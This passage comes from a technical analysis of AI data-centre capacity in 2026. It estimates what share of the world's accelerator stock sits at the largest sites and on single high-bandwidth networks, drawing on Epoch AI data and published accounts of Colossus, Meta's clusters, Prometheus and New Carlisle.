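| Any tracked site | 25% | 36% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 200,000 | 16% | 20% | 28% |
| 300,000 | 8% | 9% | 18% |
| 500,000 | 3% | 3% | 15% |

The March shares are each group's total H100e divided by 20 million. In the June version, 15 sites passed 100,000 H100e and held 3.99 million in total. Ten of those passed 200,000 and held 3.27 million. Only New Carlisle, Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta passed 300,000, and they held 1.55 million. New Carlisle was the only site above 500,000.

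The September column is rougher. It starts from the 13.9 million H100e in all tracked sites on 1 September and subtracts those in sites below each threshold, using June estimates for a few of the largest campuses. The result is divided by about 31.7 million H100e, the total stock implied by 44% coverage. That total is close to the estimated 31 million sold by the end of June, so the official coverage figure also appears to use a lag of about one quarter.

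The March columns show that the shares at 300,000 and 500,000 H100e are more reliable than the share at 100,000. Three more months of searching raised the share at 100,000 from 20% to 30% but hardly changed the other two. The very largest sites are few and well known, but any claim about sites of 100,000 H100e should allow for many that nobody has listed yet.

Excluding sites with less than 100,000 H100e removes only a tenth of the tracked total. On 1 September, 22 of the listed sites were running below that size, and together they held about 1.4 million H100e. Sites between 100,000 and 300,000 H100e held about half of the tracked capacity, more than the sites above 500,000.

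The results also depend on what counts as one site. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a site's buildings must be less than 10 km apart, so the grouping is a matter of judgement. The database lists three adjoining QTS campuses near Richmond separately, with 243,000, 183,000 and 175,000 H100e on 1 September. Counted as one site, they would have about 600,000 H100e and would raise the share in sites above 500,000 by about two percentage points.

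Lake Mariner is an example of the opposite choice. The June table lists it as one site with two users, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42. By September the database listed it as two sites at the same address, because different companies own the hardware. Splitting a site lowers the shares at high thresholds even though no chips move.

### A longer or shorter lag

The shares above are based on an assumed lag of one quarter between a chip's sale and its operation. If the lag is shorter, more of the chips sold are already running, so the tracked sites make up a smaller share. A longer lag would make the share larger.

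| Lag between sale and use | Stock running on 31 March 2026 (million H100e) | Share in tracked sites, June version | Share in tracked sites, September version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 20% | 29% |
| One quarter | 20 | 25% | 36% |
| Two quarters | 16 | 31% | 45% |

Finding eighteen more sites would have an equally large effect. For early December 2026, the same calculation changes the central figure from 46% to about 37% with no lag and about 58% with a two-quarter lag. Both are well inside the 90% interval.

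The table probably overstates the effect somewhat, because it keeps the capacity of the sites fixed. With a longer lag, each building would also have opened with older chips, which have fewer H100e per megawatt, so the estimates for sites with inferred chip types would fall along with the stock.

The lag between a chip's sale and its use may also differ between large and small sites. A single average would then distort the comparison by applying the same lag to a chip bound for a huge new campus and one bound for a spare rack. If chips for the largest campuses take longer to enter use, those campuses have a larger share of all chips sold than of chips in use.

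### The five largest sites

Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by both power and computing capacity. The data centre belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. The table gives shares of a running stock of 37 million H100e.

| Site | Hardware owner | IT power (MW) | H100e | Share of the running stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 4.0% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 2.8% |
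| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 2.2% |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 2.1% |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 2.1% |

The five sites have 4.85 million H100e, or 13% of the stock. That share could range from 12% to 15%, counting only the uncertainty about the size of the stock. The five have more than a quarter of the capacity of all 99 tracked sites, and the other 94 average about 130,000 H100e each.

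New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium chips perform fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's recent ones. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the last two sites, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta. The two differ by 1,000 H100e, while a typical error in either site's power would change its estimated capacity by tens of thousands of H100e or more.

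The five sites have five different owners, each with many other chips elsewhere, and the chips at one site don't necessarily share one network.

### A record that doubles every seven months

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the size of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 1, xAI's first site in Memphis, became the largest in September 2024, with 100,000 H100e, and reached 200,000 the following February. New Carlisle had 300,000 in June 2025, and Fairwater Atlanta had 370,000 that October. After trading the record with Prometheus, New Carlisle had 690,000 in March 2026.

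The trend has held since then. The line that the group fitted in June would reach about 1.45 million H100e in early December, close to the group's estimate of 1.475 million for Colossus 2. Even the forecast from November 2025, when Colossus 2 had only its first chips, was close, with the site leading in 2026 at 1.4 million.

Part of the growth comes from newer chips, which provide more H100e per megawatt. The record for IT power has grown only about 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI. The newer chips account for the remaining factor of 1.4 a year.

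Sites are growing so fast that a fixed threshold soon stops singling out the largest ones. A site of 100,000 H100e was the largest in the world in September 2024, and two years later more than forty sites were at least that large. Sites growing past the threshold also explain most of the rise in the last row of the threshold table, from 3% in March 2026 to 15% in September. Prometheus, for example, was just below 500,000 H100e at the end of March and well above it by the end of May.

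One way around this is to measure sites against the record size at the time. Half the record was 345,000 H100e in March 2026, and the three sites above that level held 8% of the stock. In December half the record was about 740,000, and the five largest sites, all above it, held 13%. Two of those five exceed the threshold by only 4%, so the result is sensitive to where the threshold is set. At 55% of the record, the share would have risen from 6% to 9%. Concentration at the top seems to have increased with either threshold, though two dates and a handful of sites are limited evidence.

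The share of the largest site has changed more slowly. Colossus 1 held about 3% of the running stock at the end of March 2025, New Carlisle held 3.4% a year later, and Colossus 2 holds about 4% now. The largest site has grown only slightly faster than the stock.

The largest site's share of the stock may soon fall for a while. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2's share will drop to about 2% by October 2027 if the stock keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year and the site stays at its present size. The June forecasts put QTS's campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, at 3.5 million H100e in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana at 3.7 million in January 2028, when Hyperion would hold almost 4% of the stock.

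Those dates could easily slip. The June table listed Cedar Rapids as opening with 990,000 H100e in mid-November 2026, but the site was not among the five largest in December. The June table also listed Amazon's Madison County campus as reaching 510,000 H100e by September 2026, but the September version of the database gave March 2028 instead.

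## What counts as one high-bandwidth network

Two chips in the same building may exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second or at only 100, depending on whether they are in the same rack. The share of the world's chips on one high-bandwidth network therefore depends on which connections we count. If we count only the fastest connections, and only where they join at least a thousand chips, at most about 14% of the accelerators sold by September 2026 qualify, nearly all of them Google TPUs. If we also count slower connections, almost every chip in an AI data centre is on a network, though often a small one.

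The strict definition would exclude clusters that have already trained leading models. Grok 4, for example, was trained on about 100,000 H100s. Nvidia's fastest links normally connect H100s in groups of eight, so a slower network had to join about 12,500 of these groups.

### Three levels of connection

A scale-up domain is a group of chips that exchange data over the fastest direct links. Nvidia's links are called NVLink. In Nvidia's current racks, switches let each of 72 GPUs send data to any other at full speed, so software can treat the rack almost as one very large GPU. Nvidia's older servers had eight GPUs each.

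The scale-out network connects many scale-up domains. Data leaves each GPU's rack through a network card and travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet, two standard types of network, to switches elsewhere in the building. SemiAnalysis notes that every AI cluster with a scale-up network also has a scale-out network.

Optical fibres between buildings can extend the scale-out network across a campus. Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre through fibre, so distance matters little at this scale. The main constraint is how many fibres and switches the operator is willing to pay for.

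Comparing the speeds takes some care with units. StorageReview lists 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) of NVLink bandwidth for each GPU in a GB300 rack and 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) for its network card. The NVLink figure adds up both directions, while the network card's figure is for one direction and is in bits, of which there are eight to a byte. In gigabytes per second (GB/s) each way, the comparison is

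NVLink: 1,800 ÷ 2 = 900 GB/s

network card: 800 ÷ 8 = 100 GB/s

A GPU can therefore send data nine times as fast within its rack as to another rack. The NVLink figure covers both directions, so failing to halve it would give a ratio of 18.

| Nvidia system | GPUs per scale-up domain | NVLink per GPU, each way | Network card per GPU, each way | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 9 |
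| GB300 rack | 72 | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 9 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 1,800 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 9 |

In Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, both kinds of link are four times as fast as they were for the H100, so the ratio is the same (Vera Rubin figures from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*). Nvidia increased scale-out speed partly by doubling the number of network cards per rack from 72 to 144 (chuanli11, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72*).

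### What each level carries

Developers divide a training run among chips in several ways at once, and some of these need much faster connections than others.

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and part of each batch of data.
- **Pipeline parallelism** puts successive layers of the model on different groups of chips, which pass intermediate results along like an assembly line.
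- **Tensor parallelism** splits the multiplications inside a single layer among several chips, which then have to combine their partial results before the next calculation.
- **Expert parallelism** is for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each piece of text. The experts are on different chips, so the text's intermediate results have to travel to the right ones and back.

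Tensor parallelism is the most demanding because its exchanges are so frequent. In a common arrangement, the chips that share a layer combine results twice for each layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, when they calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 layers then needs 400 exchanges for each portion of data. If each exchange moved one gigabyte per chip, all 400 would take about 0.44 seconds over a GB300's NVLink and 4 seconds over its network card. The chips would be idle for much of that time.

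Pipeline parallelism sends traffic across the boundary between two groups only twice for each portion of data, once in each direction. Data parallelism needs one large exchange per step, and the chips can do much of it while still calculating. Both work well on a scale-out network.

Expert parallelism is harder to place because any chip may need to reach any other. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives this as the reason Google changed the wiring of one of its two newest TPUs. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes the links between its Trainium3 chips as optimised for mixture-of-experts models. Developers try to keep this traffic inside a scale-up domain, but a model with many experts can outgrow a small domain.

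| Level | Bandwidth per chip, each way | Typical size | Main training traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up domain | 900 to 1,800 GB/s in Nvidia's current racks | 72 GPUs, or up to 9,600 TPUs | Tensor and expert parallelism |
| Scale-out network in a building | 100 to 200 GB/s in the same racks | Thousands to more than 100,000 chips | Pipeline and data parallelism, some expert parallelism |
| Links between buildings | Rarely public, at most the scale-out rate | Up to several hundred thousand chips | Mainly data parallelism |

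### Scale-up domains from 8 chips to 9,600

Google's largest scale-up domains contain more than a hundred times as many chips as an Nvidia rack. The table gives the maximum domain size for each system, but operators can build or rent out smaller domains.

| System | Chips in one scale-up domain | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 8 | 8 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 72 | 180 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 640 |
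| Google TPU v4 pod | 4,096 | 570 |
| Google TPU v5e pod | 256 | 50 |
| Google TPU v5p pod | 8,960 | 4,200 |
| Google TPU v6e pod | 256 | 240 |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) superpod | 9,216 | 21,000 |
| Google TPU 8t superpod | 9,600 | 31,000 |
| Google TPU 8i pod | 1,152 | 2,900 |
| Amazon Trainium2 UltraServer | 64 | 43 |
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | 144 | 183 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 |
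| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 4,000 |

The number of chips can be a poor guide to a domain's computing power. A TPU v4 pod has 57 times as many chips as a Vera Rubin rack but slightly less computing power. This comparison assumes that Vera Rubin's 8-bit speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's, the same increase that Tom's Hardware reports for 4-bit training.

Google has made both large and small pods for years. According to a history of TPUs on Google's developer site, the cheaper v5e and v6e chips form pods of up to 256, while the v4 and v5p, built for performance, form pods of 4,096 to 8,960. Ironwood continues the large line, and Peddie reports in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that its superpods have up to 9,216 chips. Matching one full superpod would take nearly 120 GB200 racks.

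Google announced two versions of the eighth generation in April 2026. The TPU 8t is mainly for training and the TPU 8i mainly for inference. Gupta and Mugazambi give only 4-bit speeds for these chips, so the table is based on the assumption that 8-bit operations run half as fast. CRN reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the 8i in its third fiscal quarter of 2026.

Amazon's domains are closer to Nvidia's in size. Its new UltraServer has 144 Trainium3 chips, with almost exactly the same computing capacity as the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack. Earlier configurations had 64 chips, according to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*, which adds that the larger domain reduces traffic between systems during training.

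Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. In *Huawei’s Interconnect Bet*, leonliao puts the CloudMatrix 384's total scale-up bandwidth at 1,075,200 Gb/s, or 350 GB/s for each of its 384 Ascend 910C chips. Based on the specifications in TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026*, the newer Atlas 950 has 16.3 million GB/s for 8,192 chips, or about 2,000 GB/s each.

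Sources differ slightly on that system's capacity. TechRadar reports 8 exaflops (8 quintillion operations per second), which would equal 4,000 H100e. Huawei specifies 58.8 quadrillion operations per second for a cabinet of 64 chips, which gives about 3,800 H100e for the 128 cabinets that hold the chips. Few of these systems can be running yet, because Huawei planned to ship their chip, the Ascend 950DT, only in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Converge Digest.

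Similar product names refer to different kinds of network. Google's "superpod" and Huawei's "SuperPoD" are each a single scale-up domain, but Nvidia's "SuperPOD" is not. Converge Digest describes the largest Vera Rubin SuperPOD as eight racks with 576 GPUs. NVLink connects the GPUs within each rack, and the slower scale-out network connects the racks.

### Oversubscription

A network can connect every chip in a building and still be too slow for all of them to use at once. Network engineers measure this as oversubscription:

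oversubscription = total bandwidth of the chips in a group ÷ bandwidth of the links that leave the group

At a ratio of 1, every chip can send data out of the group at full speed at the same time, and engineers call the network non-blocking. At a ratio of 4, each chip gets a quarter of its full speed if all of them send at once, but a few chips can still send at full speed when the rest aren't sending.

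Operators accept some oversubscription because they need fewer switches that way. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chip handles 102.4 terabits per second (Tb/s), according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). That is enough for 64 connections at 1.6 Tb/s, the speed of a Vera Rubin GPU's network connection. To link more than 64 GPUs, some of a switch's connections must lead to a second tier of switches. If 32 connections go to GPUs and 32 to the second tier, the network is non-blocking. Changing the split to 48 and 16 lets each switch serve 50% more GPUs, at an oversubscription of 3.

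Two tiers of 64-connection switches can join 64 × 32 = 2,048 GPUs without oversubscription. Splitting each GPU's 1.6 Tb/s into eight parallel networks of 200 Gb/s raises this limit because the same switch chip can serve 512 of the slower connections. Each parallel network can then reach 512 × 256, or about 131,000 GPUs. A third tier would reach more GPUs but require more switches and lengthen delays.

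Google's newest scale-out network, Virgo, is about that size. Gupta and Mugazambi describe it as a two-tier, non-blocking design with several parallel networks, connecting more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips (roughly 430,000 H100e). It can move 47 million Gb/s between one half of the chips and the other. Each chip gets about 350 Gb/s (44 GB/s) each way if that figure includes both directions, or twice as much if it includes only one.

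Google's software can spread a training run over more than a million TPUs, which Gupta and Mugazambi call "a single training cluster". A run of that size would span at least eight Virgo networks. Gupta and Mugazambi don't give the bandwidth of the links between those networks, so we can't tell how oversubscribed such a cluster would be.

The oversubscription a run can tolerate depends on what crosses the slow links. Suppose a campus has two halls with 10,000 GB300s each. At 100 GB/s per GPU, the chips in one hall can send 1,000 TB/s, but the links between the halls carry only 250 TB/s each way, so the oversubscription is 4.

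If each hall trains its own copy of a trillion-parameter model, the chips can first combine their updates within the hall. Only one combined update then has to cross between halls in each direction. At two bytes per parameter, that update is 2 TB and takes 8 milliseconds to send. Even with an oversubscription of 100, it would take 0.2 seconds, which is tolerable if a training step lasts several seconds.

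Spreading one copy's experts evenly over both halls would work much worse. Half of all expert traffic would cross between the halls, so each chip would need to send 50 GB/s across but could send only 25 GB/s. These exchanges happen in every layer that contains experts, and each would take twice as long as in a non-blocking network. The two halls therefore count as one cluster for data parallelism, but they work poorly as one for expert parallelism.

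Full bandwidth between buildings is possible but takes a lot of equipment. Broadcom makes another switch chip, Jericho 4, for linking data centres. It handles 51.2 Tb/s, and Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom designed it to interconnect over a million accelerators. If half of a chip's capacity connects to its own hall and half to the other hall, it can send 3.2 TB/s to the other hall. Each hall in the example would need about 310 of these chips for a non-blocking connection, but fewer than 80 at an oversubscription of 4.

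Large scale-up domains have bottlenecks too. Google's largest pods use a 3D torus, a grid whose edges wrap around. Each chip links directly to six neighbours, so data for a more distant chip has to pass through others. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that a message may need up to 16 hops in a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips. The TPU 8i's new layout cuts the maximum to seven.

The same torus has little capacity across its middle. Cutting it in half across its long side severs 128 links, while the 512 chips in each half have six links each. If every chip sent data to the other half at once, each could use only about 4% of its total bandwidth. By comparison, a GB300 sending data out of its rack through a non-blocking scale-out network gets 11% of its NVLink speed. Torus pods work well for training because developers arrange the computation so that most traffic is between neighbours.

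### The share of the stock under each definition

The shares below range from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The first two rows count chips sold, and the third counts chips running at the sites in Epoch AI's database.

| What counts as one network | Share in late 2025 | Share in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A scale-up domain of at least 1,000 chips | 3% at most | 14% at most |
| A scale-up domain of at least 64 chips | 60% at most | 83% at most |
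| A scale-out network at a tracked site of at least 100,000 H100e | – | 40% at most |
| A scale-out network of any size | Nearly all | Nearly all |

Only the TPU v4, v5p and Ironwood mattered for the first row in 2025. In Epoch AI's sales figures up to early November 2025, these three total about 0.53 million H100e, out of 3.1 million for all TPUs. Most of Google's capacity was in v6e chips, whose pods have at most 256 chips. The world's stock in the same data was about 17 million H100e, after correcting Amazon's total for the later Trainium2 disclosure, so large-pod TPUs made up 3% of it.

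The share has since risen quickly because Google moved to Ironwood. Broadcom shipped 1 million H100e of TPUs in the second quarter of 2026 and 2 million in the third. If it shipped about 0.9 million in each of the two quarters before those, a level between those of the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the total for the twelve months is 4.8 million. Adding the large-pod chips from before October 2025 gives about 5.3 million, or just under 14% of the 39 million H100e sold by the end of September 2026.

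This is an upper bound because it treats every TPU from the past year as a large-pod chip, when some were still v6e. Josh You found that TPU shipments rose about 65% in the third quarter, to roughly 800,000, which implies about 485,000 in the second. The second-quarter chips averaged 2.1 H100e each. An Ironwood counts for 2.3 and a v6e for 0.9, so if the shipments contained only those two chips, Ironwoods made up over 90% of the capacity. The v6e share was probably larger in the preceding quarters, since v6e chips made up more than three-quarters of the TPU capacity shipped in October 2025.

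The TPU 8i is another reason to expect a lower figure if a domain must have several thousand chips rather than one thousand. The third-quarter average of 2.5 H100e per chip is above Ironwood's, so Broadcom was probably already shipping a fair number of eighth-generation chips. If 8i chips made up half of that quarter's capacity, and v6e chips made up half of TPU capacity in late 2025 and a quarter in early 2026, the share in pods of several thousand chips is about 9%.

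Installation delays also lower the share, because so many of these chips are new. With a one-quarter lag, the upper bound is about 11% of the chips running in September 2026. All these figures depend on the TPU estimates, which could easily be off by 40% in either direction.

Huawei's Atlas 950 could not change the result much. If Huawei put a year's output at the 2025 level into these systems, they would hold a little over 1% of the world's stock. Under the strict definition, the answer therefore depends mostly on Google's TPUs. Epoch AI found that TPUs gave Google more AI computing capacity than anyone else at the end of 2025, and some of the newer ones are for Anthropic.

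If the minimum is 64 chips, Nvidia's 72-GPU racks also count. Epoch AI judges that this rack is by far the most popular way to deploy Blackwell chips. All Blackwells, TPUs and Trainium2s together came to about 10.4 million H100e by early November 2025, or 60% of the stock. The share that met the 64-chip minimum was somewhat lower, since some Blackwells are in eight-GPU servers.

Most of the rest were older Nvidia chips and AMD GPUs, which also normally come eight to a server. Together with Huawei's chips and Amazon's oldest ones, they made up almost 7 million of the 39 million H100e sold by September 2026, or 17%, and that share will keep shrinking. At most 83% was therefore in rack-scale domains or larger, and the real figure may be nearer three-quarters because sales of eight-GPU servers have continued. But a GB200 rack has only 180 H100e, so the rack-scale share indicates how modern the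 stock is, not how large a model anyone could train on it.

Scale-out networks of any size include almost all chips in AI data centres, but that share is no more helpful, since two connected racks would qualify. The definition needs a minimum size, and site size is the best available evidence for large networks. The share in networks of at least 100,000 H100e would reach 40% only if every tracked site of that size were a single cluster, although large sites missing from the database could add to it. How much lower the true share is depends on how the owners wired their halls together and how much oversubscription a training run can tolerate.

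## Known facilities: how much of a site works as one cluster

The few large training runs with published sizes mostly used between half and three-quarters of the chips at their sites. The best-documented sites are older and much smaller than today's largest sites. The largest of the published runs used about 100,000 H100s, while Colossus 2, now the largest site, has almost fifteen times that capacity.

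Epoch AI cautions that the buildings of one site "may or may not be networked together". A large training run proves that a large network exists. But even a site with every server on one network may not work as one training cluster, because the owner can divide the chips among several runs, use some to serve users, rent some out and keep others as spares.

### Colossus 1 and 2

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 280,000 in July 2025. It contains Nvidia H100s, H200s and GB200s, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic turns to SpaceX for Claude capacity*. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the total at more than 220,000 GPUs. Since an H200 counts as one H100e and a GB200 as 2.5, about 40,000 of the GPUs would have to be GB200s to make 280,000 H100e.

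That mix makes it harder to use the whole site for one run. The GB200s would be idle more than half the time if each got the same amount of work as an H100. Developers can give the faster chips more work, but then they have to balance the load between two kinds of machine with different memory and networks.

The clearest evidence of a large run at Colossus 1 is Grok 4, for which xAI used roughly 100,000 H100s. The run almost certainly took place there, because Colossus 2 had no chips running until October 2025, three months after Grok 4 came out. A run of that size would have filled Colossus 1 in late 2024 but used only half of it from February 2025.

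In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1. It said the extra capacity would directly benefit subscribers to its Claude models, which means inference. Colossus 1 may therefore be used mainly to answer users, less than two years after it became the world's largest AI data centre. Anthropic could still run a large training job there, because the network is still in place and the company trains models on Nvidia GPUs. But SpaceXAI, which owns the chips, can't do so during the rental.

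Colossus 2 is also partly rented out. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and lists the coding company Cursor as another user of Colossus 2. xAI was to keep running its own work on Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), but Willison noted in June that Google had also bought capacity from xAI. SpaceXAI could therefore use all of the site's 1.475 million H100e only if it took back every rented chip.

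Before the deal, xAI may not have been using its chips very intensively. The Miami Herald (2026) reported an internal memo that put the company's compute utilisation at 11%, but did not define the measure. If it means the share of the chips' rated speed that xAI's programs achieved, 11% is low but does not mean that 89% of the chips were idle. Meta's largest published run, described below, achieved about 23% of the H100's rated 8-bit speed with every chip working.

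Colossus 2 has about as much computing capacity per megawatt as sites with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If it contains only Blackwells, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, it has about 590,000 GPUs in about 8,200 racks. A training run with as much computing capacity as Grok 4's would need 40,000 of those GPUs, or 7% of the site.

### Meta's two clusters of 24,576 GPUs

Meta has published far more about its networks than most owners have. In March 2024 it announced two clusters with 24,576 H100s each (Meta, 2024). It built one with InfiniBand and the other with RoCE, a technique that lets machines write directly into each other's memory over Ethernet. Both gave each GPU a connection of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. Meta wanted to compare the two technologies at full scale, and reported that it had trained large models on both without network bottlenecks.

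When Meta first tested its large clusters, the GPUs exchanged data at 10% to 90% of the expected speed. Engineers then changed how data was routed and modified the scheduling software to place each job on GPUs that were close together in the network. These changes raised the speed above 90%, as in small clusters. A count of connected chips can therefore overstate what a newly assembled cluster can do.

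In *Meta's H100 clusters*, Lockwood describes each cluster as eight pods of 3,072 GPUs. The network is non-blocking within a pod but oversubscribed 7 to 1 between pods, so each GPU gets about 7 gigabytes per second if all of them send data to other pods at once.

That is still enough for data parallelism. A pod can send 3,072 × 50 ÷ 7, or about 22,000, gigabytes per second. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so an update at two bytes per parameter is 810 gigabytes. If each pod trained its own copy, sending one combined update out of the pod would take about 0.04 seconds.

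Meta trained Llama 3 on the Ethernet cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training on about 16,000 GPUs, or two-thirds of the cluster. Over 54 days, 466 interruptions stopped the job, and 419 of them were unexpected, or about one every three hours. The job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, because Meta had shortened restarts and built tools to find faults quickly.

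Meta planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. The two clusters it had built for its largest language models, with 49,152 GPUs between them, would hold 14% of those H100s and 8% of Meta's planned total capacity, which included other chips and came to nearly 600,000 H100e. The remaining chips were not necessarily scattered in small groups. Each of the two clusters has 1.7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, today's largest site.

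### Five emptied buildings

A cluster of 24,576 H100s used all the power in one of Meta's standard buildings, so a larger cluster had to span several. Meta (2025) reports that it emptied five production data centres and built a single cluster of 129,000 H100s within months. The distances between buildings were short because Meta usually puts five or more identical buildings in one place.

The data centres were serving live users when Meta cleared them. Meta moved their work elsewhere, dug new trenches for optical fibre, quadrupled the network capacity and designed robots to move racks, Converge Digest reports. Oladimeji (2025), in *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*, reports that Meta moved thousands of racks and quotes Meta's Yee Jiun Song on how expensive it is to take such facilities out of service.

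Meta consolidated buildings and power more than AI chips. Converge Digest describes the 129,000-GPU cluster as new, and none of these accounts mentions Meta collecting H100s that were already running elsewhere. After a cutoff, an owner would have to disconnect working accelerators, transport them and reinstall them, which Meta apparently did not do. Meta's experience does suggest that an owner could have the buildings and network ready within months if it gave up other work.

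The new cluster's 129,000 H100s equaled 37% of the 350,000 that Meta had planned to own, compared with 14% for the two earlier clusters together. The new cluster's share of Meta's stock fell as the company bought more chips. By August 2025, Meta had more than 600,000 H100e of Nvidia GPUs (Bland, 2025, *AI Infra at Meta*), so the cluster made up at most 21% of them.

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes the network Meta designed for clusters of this size. Each building contains several zones, and the oversubscription is 2.8 both between zones and between buildings, compared with 7 in the Llama 3 network. If each GPU's connection is still 400 gigabits per second, it can send about 18 gigabytes per second to another building when all GPUs send at once.

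Delays grow faster than the bandwidth falls. A message to another rack in the same zone takes 7 times as long to arrive as one between GPUs in the same rack. A message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and one to another building takes 30 times as long. Nvidia's standard communication software also took more than four minutes to connect 96,000 GPUs at the start of a job, so Meta rewrote much of it.

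### A run on 98,000 GPUs

Meta has briefly used most of a cluster like this for one run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a failure-recovery method on 98,304 H100s in four buildings. That is an average of 24,576 per building, exactly the size of each 2024 cluster. The paper doesn't name the location, but the GPU and building counts suggest that the test ran on four of the five emptied data centres. If so, it used 76% of the cluster.

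The test divided the GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each with its own copy of a model with several trillion parameters. Meta's design keeps each group within one building, so only data-parallel updates cross between buildings. Each H100 performed about 450 trillion operations per second. At that speed and with no failures, the 98,304 GPUs would need a little over four months to perform the 500 trillion trillion operations that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4.

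Something fails often at this scale. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. In ordinary synchronous training, one failure stops every GPU, and restarting takes about 10 minutes. The share of time spent on useful training is then

effective training time = (18 − 10) ÷ 18 = 44%

With the new method, only the group with the failed GPU has to restart. The whole run stops for about 3 minutes, and then 11 of the 12 groups keep training for the remaining 7 minutes of the repair:

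effective training time = (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

These percentages determine how much a developer gains from a bigger cluster. Meta also runs a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, which spends 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. Tripling the number of GPUs to 98,000 would get 1.4 times as much training done if the job spent 44% of its time on useful training, and about 2.6 times as much at 80%.

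The 44% may be too pessimistic. The job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per thousand servers. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. Synchronous training would then be effective 80% of the time even with 10-minute restarts, and the new method would raise that to 93%. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the 18-minute figure to production data but don't explain why failures per server would be almost three times as common in the larger run.

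Meta's researchers ran the full-scale test only once, and briefly, because it needed so many GPUs. They planned to repeat it when 100,000 GPUs were available for training again. So even an owner with a large enough network may seldom have all the GPUs on it free at once. The 32,000-GPU job may be a better guide to everyday use. If it ran on the 129,000-GPU cluster, it used about a quarter of the cluster's GPUs.

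### Prometheus

Meta's current flagship, Prometheus in Ohio, is spread over several standard buildings, weatherproof tents and rented space in neighbouring data centres, though Meta calls it one cluster. Meta says it is also adapting its software for training across data centres that are far apart.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest network that Meta has described in detail since the H100 clusters, with 83,000 GB200s in five buildings of about 30 megawatts each. The network probably belongs to Prometheus, because the paper describes the facility as part of a larger one-gigawatt cluster, which matches what Meta has said about Prometheus.

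At 2.5 H100e per chip, the 83,000 GB200s come to about 208,000 H100e, or 27% of Epoch AI's December estimate for Prometheus. The conversion works well here, since Meta projected that each GB200 would train models 2.4 times as fast as an H100. The 27% is a minimum, and the true share on one network could be much higher. Meta expected the five buildings to join a larger cluster, so it doubled the usual scale-out bandwidth of each GPU to 100 gigabytes per second.

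Meta has trained models across large parts of that facility. In synchronous training, tens of thousands of GPUs pause and resume together, and the resulting swings in electricity demand can damage equipment or disturb the grid. Ardestani and colleagues show how their software removed these swings on a "region-scale training cluster", but don't say how many GPUs the run used.

They also considered moving racks between parts of the five buildings to balance the power supply, but rejected this for the AI racks because crews would have to re-lay a lot of fibre and interrupt the cluster's work. The possible gain was only 5% to 10% of the power, and a company that could no longer buy chips would have a much stronger reason to accept the disruption.

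### New Carlisle, Fairwater and a Google campus

Epoch AI's data on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's largest sites cover the capacity, the owner and often the user, but not the network or the size of any run. The data still give some idea of which sites would be easiest to use as one cluster.

New Carlisle looks like a strong candidate for a site that works as one cluster. Its chips have only one listed user, Anthropic. They also seem to be mostly of one type, since the site's capacity per megawatt is close to that of Amazon's Trainium2 campus in Mississippi. If all of them are Trainium2s, the 818,000 H100e amount to about 1.2 million chips in 19,000 groups of 64. A run on the whole site would have to synchronize more than ten times as many chips as Meta's test did. Anthropic also uses Trainium chips to serve users, and some of those chips are probably at New Carlisle.

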